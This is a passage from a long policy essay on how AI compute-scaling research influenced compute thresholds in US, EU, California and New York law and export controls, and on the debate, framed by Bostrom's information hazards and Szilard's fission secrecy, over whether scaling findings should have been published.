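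Random selection would solve the second problem. A forecasting group could offer a new report to 200 interested funds and give it to a randomly chosen half a year before the rest. If changes in the funds' AI holdings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average difference between the two groups would have to exceed 1.96 × 10 × √(2/100), or about 2.8 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is a large shift for one report to cause, so the trial might need several reports or many more funds. The researchers would also need data on the funds' private holdings, which quarterly filings omit.

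Such a trial would be awkward for a group that worries about AI, because if the report did increase investment, the group would have sped up AI development. The trial would also measure the effect on investors who have already lived through ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so it would provide little evidence of how forecasts affected a manager in 2020 who had never seen a large language model make money. The memos from that time and the people who wrote them are probably the only good evidence left about those earlier decisions, and the people's memories are getting less reliable every year.

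## How laws and governments used compute trends

Investors keep most of their memos private, but legislators publish drafts, committee analyses and official guidance. These documents show how governments used compute trends, and sometimes whose figures they relied on. They are the best evidence of what the research achieved for AI governance, which can be compared with its spillover to investors.

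### Why governments regulate compute

Lawmakers regulating powerful AI have to define which models a law covers, preferably before anyone has built them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using compute to do this. Lennart Heim had also helped write the 2022 paper on compute trends. The 2024 paper compares compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds that compute has four advantages.

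- Governments can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres as large as the one thought to have trained GPT-4 existed in 2023.
- Its owner can withhold it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict one used for encryption. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can turn customers away.
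- Regulators can count it. Chips have known speeds, while a researcher's talent has no comparable unit.
- Few companies supply it. One manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips.

A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, so a regulator also needs the operator's records, which may contain private information.

Regulating AI through compute makes sense only if compute strongly affects what AI can do. To argue that it does, Sastry and colleagues reprint a chart from the 2020 scaling-law paper and write that investments in compute "have reliably delivered capability improvements". A company raising money would make the same argument, so it is hard to argue publicly for regulating compute without also helping the case for buying it a little.

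### How lawmakers chose the numbers

| Measure | Compute threshold | Main duties | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs and share safety-test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
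| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Sastry and colleagues wrote that before the executive order, the government usually learned of a new model when its developer announced it. In February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Sastry and colleagues thought the drafters had meant it to cover future models. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. At the roughly 40% of full speed that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, it would take about a month. The two thresholds are therefore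 consistent with each other, which suggests that the drafters understood how developers train large models.

It is less clear why the drafters chose 10^26 and not, say, 5 × 10^25. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules based on models' size, calls the number arbitrary. The origin of the EU's number is also unclear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, says only that legislators "likely" set it to capture the most advanced models of the time. Since even the Commission's own advisers had to guess, the drafters probably took the unit and a rough idea of the largest models' size from trend research, then picked a round number.

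Official guidance gives clearer evidence of influence. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, cites Epoch AI for its estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The study by Erben and colleagues uses Epoch AI's charts of compute growth and model performance. Two of its authors, Heim and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, had measured the trend and were by then advising the regulator on where to put the threshold.

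California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described this as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, citing a blog post about Meta's Llama 3 by Factorial Funds, an investment firm. Two months later, Epoch AI put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the threshold only twice the compute of the leading models. The legislature would have done better with Epoch AI's estimate than with the investor's, though critics of scaling research worry about influence in the other direction, from research to investors.

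The committee also quoted the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published Paul Scharre's projections from Epoch AI's data. The think tank said that "current trends point to a future of vastly more powerful AI systems", and the committee used the passage to argue for writing rules before any harm occurred. Amodei and Hernandez had wanted something close to this from their 2018 post on training compute.

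SB 53 replaced the vetoed bill and kept its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", among the bill's supporters. In June 2024 the committee had expected the threshold to be well above the compute used for any model, but by the time the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which used about five times the threshold.

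### How quickly a threshold ages

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used compute trends to forecast how many models the thresholds would cover.

| Threshold | Released models, April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

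A regulator with a small staff needs this kind of forecast. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raise its compute threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. But the higher threshold would probably cover far more than 20 models by 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the increase would offset only about 17 months of growth.

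Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. But they also note that as algorithms improve, a model needs less compute to reach a given ability, so a regulator that wants to cover models with that ability would have to lower the threshold. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading developers or every model that has a particular dangerous ability, and the EU's law doesn't fully settle this.

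Governments have left themselves ways to adjust their compute thresholds. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and California's technology department must recommend any updates every year from 2027. Lawmakers have also come to rely more on revenue. New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and $100 million in total. The amended version uses revenue above $500 million instead (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A revenue test spares small companies even if they train a large model, so the exact compute threshold matters less.

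Compute thresholds can still cause political disputes. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that its threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover start-ups. The forecast of 165 models gives his objection some support, although one company can release several of them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes another draft, which would stop states for three years from enforcing laws on the development of AI models, so the state thresholds may not last.

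### Whether compute measures danger

The main objection to these laws is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and an even worse one to how much harm it could cause. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, yet training it took less than half the compute set as the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fifth of California's. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of R1's compute was used for later training, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

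Developers have also moved more of their computing to later stages. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But a training total leaves out the compute that a finished model uses to reason through each answer, which can greatly improve its results. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. New York dropped such models from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models, so it also misses specialised ones. A model designed solely to work with viruses could be dangerous at a far smaller size, which is why the executive order had a separate threshold for biology.

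Defenders accept much of this. Erben and colleagues say that the link between compute and ability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They still defend compute because they consider the alternatives worse for this purpose. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the figure against chips and cloud records, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Even *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as the most practical measure for now, but it asks for an alternative based on what models can do.

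*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. The EU's law works much like this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a scheme in which crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and precautions. Under the EU's law, a provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks the relevant abilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

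This reply is convincing for the EU but less so for California, because only the EU's law lets a regulator later cover models that fall below the compute threshold. The California legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed.

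### Public computing and national build-outs

Governments also used compute trends as a reason to expand AI. Companies' largest training runs had grown much faster than university budgets, and Sastry and colleagues describe public computing programmes in the United States, Britain and the EU as a response. Their sources on this gap include a study led by Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu. In 2019, OpenAI had cited its own analysis of compute trends when it asked policymakers to fund academic computing.

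Often the same document both regulated AI development and supported public computing. The 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs and told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of a national AI research computing service. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers and start-ups. The planning would cost an estimated $2.5 million, far less than companies spend, but a fully built cluster would be an investment in capabilities as well as a place to test safety.

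In 2025 the EU announced a larger programme, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if the chips were no faster than H100s, one site could do about 2 × 10^26 operations in two months at Meta's efficiency. The EU therefore plans to help pay for machines that could train a model with 20 times the compute at which its law presumes a systemic risk. The two policies are compatible if developers follow the law, but the same institution is both promoting and regulating AI.

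The British government accepted a plan to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. If it grew as fast as the compute used in the leading training runs, it would expand about 3,000-fold over five years. The growth in training compute can explain why officials wanted more computing, but not how much they asked for.

Power planning followed a similar course in the United States. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to find public land for gigawatt-scale AI data centres, and that July President Trump replaced the order with one meant to speed up permits. In August 2024 Epoch AI had named electricity as the tightest limit on training. But OpenAI was asking the White House for help with power at about the same time, so officials would have heard of the problem without reading a forecast. Trump also hosted the announcement of Stargate, which private investors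 were to pay for. Congress's China commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. By then companies had commercial reasons to build, and the government mainly helped by clearing obstacles.

### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. Sastry and colleagues describe the purpose as slowing rivals' technology, especially their military technology. People worried about AI's dangers could also support the rules because an agreement on safety may be easier to reach if fewer countries can train the largest models.

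The compute trend makes such a ban look more powerful. If leading developers use five times as much compute each year while a rival's supply stays fixed, the rival falls behind by a factor of 25 in two years. This assumes that the rival can't find other chips or use its own more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first version of the rules, and the results showed how much a developer could do with them. Critics also feared that the ban would push China to build its own chip industry, and pointed to an advanced chip in Huawei's 2023 phones. Others replied that China had been trying to build one for years.

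In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that placed controls on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials had first used to ask American developers for safety tests. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes the framework's aim as maintaining the lead of the United States and its allies. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May.

Export controls probably added to the pressure to build at home, because it is hard for a government to treat compute as an ordinary purchase while restricting it abroad as a strategic weapon. The controls are weaker evidence that published trends drove the policy, because the rules were based on chip speed, which officials could learn from manufacturers, and the United States had restricted computer exports to rivals since the Cold War.

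### Which uses needed public figures

| Use | Did it need public figures? | Could confidential reports have served? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first thresholds | Yes, because governments couldn't require companies to report | Only once a law demanded them |
| Forecasting how many models a threshold will catch | Partly | Mostly, if every large developer reports |
| Checking a developer's report | Partly, for comparison with similar models | Yes, with access to chip and cloud records |
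| Arguing in public about where the threshold should be | Yes | No |
| Planning electricity supply | Only for long-range forecasts | Yes, because data centres must apply for a connection |
| Enforcing export controls | No | Yes, from manufacturers and customers |

Public data on model size mattered most at the start. Before October 2023, a legislator who wanted to know how large the leading models were had to use outside estimates or trust what companies chose to disclose. Once a reporting law is in force, a regulator can collect better data than Epoch AI can. Some public data is still useful for enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. To spot one, a regulator needs to know how other models perform.

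Confidential reporting also has risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's files would be a prime target for spies, and that staff who move between the regulator and the companies could carry secrets with them. Secrecy can also increase suspicion between countries. Sastry and colleagues point to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles put pressure on the United States to build more of its own. Published figures on computing could prevent a similar mistake, though accurate figures could also show a government that it is behind.

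Investors needed public compute figures much less than legislators did. Anthropic's spring 2023 pitch deck gave the planned training compute of its next model as 10^25 FLOP, the number the EU later adopted as its threshold. Prospective investors could therefore see Anthropic's plans about six months before the US government required any such report. Factorial Funds could work out Llama 3's compute because Meta had published the model's size and training data. Public estimates were more useful to people without access to the companies, such as funds that trade chip shares.

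Timing also limits how much this part of the research could have guided investment. Most of the work on thresholds came after ChatGPT, when investors already had a popular product to judge by. The scaling laws of 2020 came early enough to influence the decisions that led to ChatGPT, but regulators made little use of their detail. Legislators need to know that more compute tends to make models more capable, and roughly how much the largest models use. They have almost no need for the exponents that developers use to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text.

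Compute trends have been of real but modest value to governance so far. The executive order lasted less than 15 months, and three months after its revocation only two released models were thought to have passed its threshold. The EU's law covers many more models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and notes that it has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois. Safety frameworks and incident reports give outsiders new information, but it is too early to say whether they have prevented any serious harm. The published counts of training compute probably still helped governance more than they helped investors, most of whom had other ways to learn what they needed.

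## The argument over keeping such findings quiet

OpenAI's researchers could have studied scaling laws and kept the results within the company. They could still have used their forecasts to plan safety work, and competitors would have had one less reason to train larger models. Some people who worry about AI wish the researchers had done this. Others think secrecy would have kept the knowledge from everyone except the AI companies.

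### Harm from a finding that contains no secret

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classifies the ways true information can do harm. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is an obvious example. A less obvious one is an attention hazard, his term for when drawing attention to a powerful idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. Anyone looking for a way to do something has a huge number of options to consider, and a hint about the most promising ones saves them much of the searching.

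A hypothetical company has ten possible directions for its AI research. Only one will pay off, and testing each takes a year and $5 million. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 tests and cost $27.5 million on average. If a hint in a competitor's paper leads the company to the right direction first, it needs only one test, even if the paper contains nothing the company couldn't have looked up.

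Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders, thinks the 2020 scaling-law paper pulled attention, including competitors' attention, towards scaling faster, though he doesn't think it gave away a dangerous secret. Developers read the paper closely enough to copy its mistaken advice about model size. Baidu and a mostly academic team had already published similar findings, but this doesn't fully answer Ellen, because Bostrom warns that further discussion of a public idea can still make it more prominent.

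Withholding the equations would have achieved little, though, if OpenAI had still published GPT-3 and sold access to it. Bostrom points out that just showing that something is possible can help others repeat it. Research divisions at Google, DeepMind and Meta reacted much more clearly to GPT-3 than to the paper. To avoid attracting attention, OpenAI would also have had to withhold GPT-3, its most impressive result.

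Dario Amodei's original plan, to build GPT-3 quickly and not release it at once, came closer to this. Bostrom illustrates a weakness in such plans with the example of a country that is far ahead in weapons research. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new ones faster won't lengthen its lead, and both sides will reach more destructive weapons sooner. He advises a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

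Keeping a finding quiet also fails if one researcher publishes it. Suppose several teams have made the same finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one team makes this mistake is 41% with five teams (1 − 0.9^5) and 88% with twenty. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing.

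Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give an invented example from biosecurity. One researcher publishes a warning that a biological agent could be used to attack a country's water supply, but is careful in describing the methods. Another then publishes genetic sequences and laboratory procedures. Both want to prevent harm, but the second researcher's publication defeats the purpose of the first one's caution.

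### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

henryaj suggests that people worried about AI should have begun as Leo Szilard did. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and tried for years to keep work on it secret. He later pressed the American government to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In henryaj's view, the people who worked out scaling laws skipped Szilard's first plan and went straight to his second.

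Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' own papers, that the first plan was very hard to carry out. Szilard needed to know whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, because those neutrons could split other nuclei. In February 1939 he wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was likely to find out, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

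At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

By mid-March the Columbia group had found the neutrons. Fermi still opposed secrecy but agreed to follow a majority decision, which is a standard remedy for the unilateralist's curse. The group asked its journal to delay the papers. Szilard and his friends then won support from other American laboratories and leading British physicists. Under their scheme, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back. Friendly laboratories would exchange manuscripts.

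Joliot's team refused because they disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to somebody who published first. An inaccurate American news release had also led them to think the key result was already public. In April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart credits the French results with setting off official research programmes in both countries, even though the other laboratories had held back their findings.

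Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly withheld the figure. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. By that summer American physicists had set up a committee, without government involvement, to review papers on fission before publication.

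But keeping research quiet can also reveal that it is under way. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme.

Secrecy succeeded in 1940 because of conditions that scaling research lacked. Scientists had accepted censorship because of the war, and the carbon measurement was hard enough that a rival could get it wrong. Looking for scaling laws takes few resources. An academic team published one in 2019 using only small models, and any large technology company could have repeated the work.

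The closest parallel to the carbon figure is probably DeepMind's 2022 correction of how to divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. If DeepMind had kept the correction to itself, competitors might have gone on wasting much of their money for some time. But OpenAI's 2020 paper had misled them about this division in the first place, which complicates the claim that publishing that paper helped them.

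### The case for publishing

Developers can measure scaling on their own models whether or not anyone publishes. If researchers outside the companies keep quiet, the companies can still act on what they know, while officials and the public can rely only on what the companies tell them.

Some evidence suggests that insiders do know more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months generally took between six and eighteen. Leaders may have had better information, or they may be optimists who happened to live through fast progress. Either way, an official who dismissed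 their statements as sales talk would have been badly prepared for that progress.

Publication also allows people to correct each other. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months was misleading as a long-run trend, and other researchers could show this because OpenAI had named the systems behind it. DeepMind could correct OpenAI's advice on model size because OpenAI had described its experiments. A mistake in a company's unpublished work can last much longer, and an exaggerated claim to investors may never reach anyone able to check it.

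Both arguments are awkward for people who want AI to slow down. DeepMind's correction also showed all developers how to get more from their compute. And if most people underestimate AI, accurate figures will raise their expectations, including those of investors.

### What forecasters and laboratories did

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, posted in September 2020, Ajeya Cotra asked people not to share her report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter (Cotra, 2020). She explained that her employer, Open Philanthropy, had not yet adopted the conclusions and that the report might contain errors. Neither reason concerns speeding up AI. She had also posted a link that anyone could open, so she was asking people to read the report carefully rather than to keep it secret.

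People still disagree about how open Open Philanthropy was. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter says that confidentiality about its beliefs had a significant effect at the time. Another recalls that it published reports to improve the debate and wasn't trying to promote a view. The second commenter says its median AI timeline was roughly 30 years in about 2020. An investor who saw that estimate would have had little reason to hurry.

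Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It did publish research on making models behave well and on checking whether they do. It had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

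According to the same statement, training leading models still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which left "a lot more room for further growth". This is close to a pure attention hazard, because it contains no method but points to where money could go. Within about a month, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors how much compute its next model would need. Under its policy, Anthropic withheld its methods from competitors but continued to argue for scale.

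OpenAI also released GPT-4 that March. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and the amount of text used to train it.

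Yet the GPT-4 Technical Report did say that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Someone deciding whether to finance a very large training run would learn more from that than from GPT-4's parameter count.

Companies have disclosed less since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Training compute was one of the subjects companies were least open about, and by 2026 outsiders usually had to estimate it.

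### Who can still see the figures

Companies now keep secret much of what a safety-minded researcher might have wanted to hide, including the best ways to divide a training budget. But they still use these methods and advertise the results. Training compute for leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year as companies disclosed less. Secrecy hasn't stopped the growth, though competitors might have grown even faster with better information.

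The secrecy is also incomplete. Staff take what they know to other companies, as Geoffrey Irving did when he brought his memo on scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind. DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model and the number of training tokens, so the unilateralist's curse applies to companies as well as to individual scientists.

Szilard wanted to share results with physicists in friendly countries and keep them from governments he feared. A company shares its plans with investors, because it needs their money, but not with academics, small developers or outside safety researchers. Regulators learn only what the law requires or the company volunteers. An investment firm connected with Sequoia Capital could pay Epoch AI for research on scaling reinforcement learning, which a small university group usually can't afford. Secrecy therefore mostly hurts people who have little influence over how fast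 AI develops.

The physicists' committee of 1940 used a different arrangement. Its chairman, Gregory Breit, circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of scientists and expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would keep the credit. AI companies could similarly show their scaling results to independent researchers and regulators first, and to everyone else after a delay. However, the war helped Breit persuade people, and his authors weren't trying to sell shares to investors.

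### Whether charities should pay for forecasts

In 2026 people in effective altruism argued about whether forecasting does enough good to deserve charitable money. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a forum post by someone who was once a top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, gives a rough estimate that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The post also describes the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, as having received millions. The group replied that it hadn't, and the author promised a correction.

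The post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors can count the hens that campaigns have freed from cages and the lives that malaria charities have saved, but can find very few cases where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. It mainly criticizes collecting probabilities from groups of forecasters. In the LessWrong comments, the author extends the criticism to "AI 2027", whose predictions he expects to fail. He fears that AI safety researchers will then look like the boy who cried wolf.

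The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on such grants, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and had advised senior American security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so readers can't judge whether the institute's work improved their decisions. In one public example, the institute's forecasts suggested that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better ones.

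He also argued that as forecasts of AI progress become sharper, "talent and money can be allocated more efficiently." This helps an investor choosing between AI companies as much as a charity choosing between safety projects.

Some critics made nearly the opposite complaint. When the Swift Centre's representative mentioned advising leading AI laboratories, a commenter said this felt "likely net negative", but admitted not having enough information to know. The representative replied that the same reasoning would count against testing models for dangerous behaviour. Someone answered that they weakly suspected nearly all work with the laboratories supports dangerous acceleration, but thought the opposing view was almost as strong.

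A forecast that changes no decisions can't speed up AI, so the two complaints can both be right only if forecasts help companies more than they help the charities and governments that donors had in mind. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) offers a little evidence for this. It discusses "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027". The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up. For example, Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate in summer 2024, and expected revenue to cover training runs of over $100 million by 2023. His political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Investors could have made good use of the technical predictions, but governments needed accurate political and cultural ones at least as much.

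Coefficient Giving, the main funder, had already closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, including its AI fund. One commenter on the post put the closed fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

Cheap AI forecasts may settle part of the dispute. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Charities therefore have less reason to pay people for routine forecasts. Forecasts will also be harder to keep quiet, because anyone can ask an AI system for one based on the same public data.

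### One test for four kinds of output

Research on scaling and timelines produces very different kinds of output, so judging each kind separately is more useful than applying a single rule on publication. The main questions are who would learn something new from it, who already knew it, and whether a partial release would keep the public benefit.

| Output | Who learns something new | Who already knew | Does a partial release keep the public benefit? |
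|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling method | Competitors without one, and investors who doubt that scale works | Its developer, and companies that have run similar tests | Mostly, because few officials need the exponents |
| Dataset of training compute | Regulators, academics, journalists and outside investors | Each developer, about its own models | Yes after a short delay, but only partly if the names are missing |
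| Timeline forecast | Officials, the public and investors new to AI | Company leaders, who have forecasts of their own | Only if the reasoning and the uncertainty stay with the date |
| Persuasive essay | People who had not thought about the subject | Specialists, who know most of the facts | Hardly, unless the author sends it privately to officials |

The case for restraint is strongest when a scaling method is still new. In 2020 OpenAI could have announced that loss falls predictably with scale and kept the equations to itself. That would have warned officials while leaving competitors to work out the details. But the announcement would still have drawn attention to scaling, and outsiders would have found it much harder to spot the mistake about model size.

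Keeping a dataset quiet makes the least sense, because developers already know their own figures and outsiders don't. Publication can do some harm, since a company that learns how far behind it is may spend more to catch up. Delaying publication by six months would make the figures less useful to competitors and would hardly hinder regulators. Replacing named systems with yearly totals would be a worse compromise, because outsiders could no longer check which systems had produced a trend, as Sevilla and colleagues did with OpenAI's trend.

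The date is the easiest part of a timeline forecast to repeat and the least informative on its own. Cotra asked people to keep the charts and the reasoning together, but a forecaster can't enforce such a request. People who repeated the date in "AI 2027" often left out the authors' doubts about it. Printing the range of uncertainty on every chart would probably work better, since people would have to remove it deliberately.

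An essay usually contains few new facts, and its author wants it to attract attention. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description can affect people in ways that a dry account of the same events doesn't. An author who wants to prepare officials without exciting investors could write to them privately. Szilard did this in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein approached the American government about uranium. The government set up a committee that did almost nothing for months, and the government later built the bomb.
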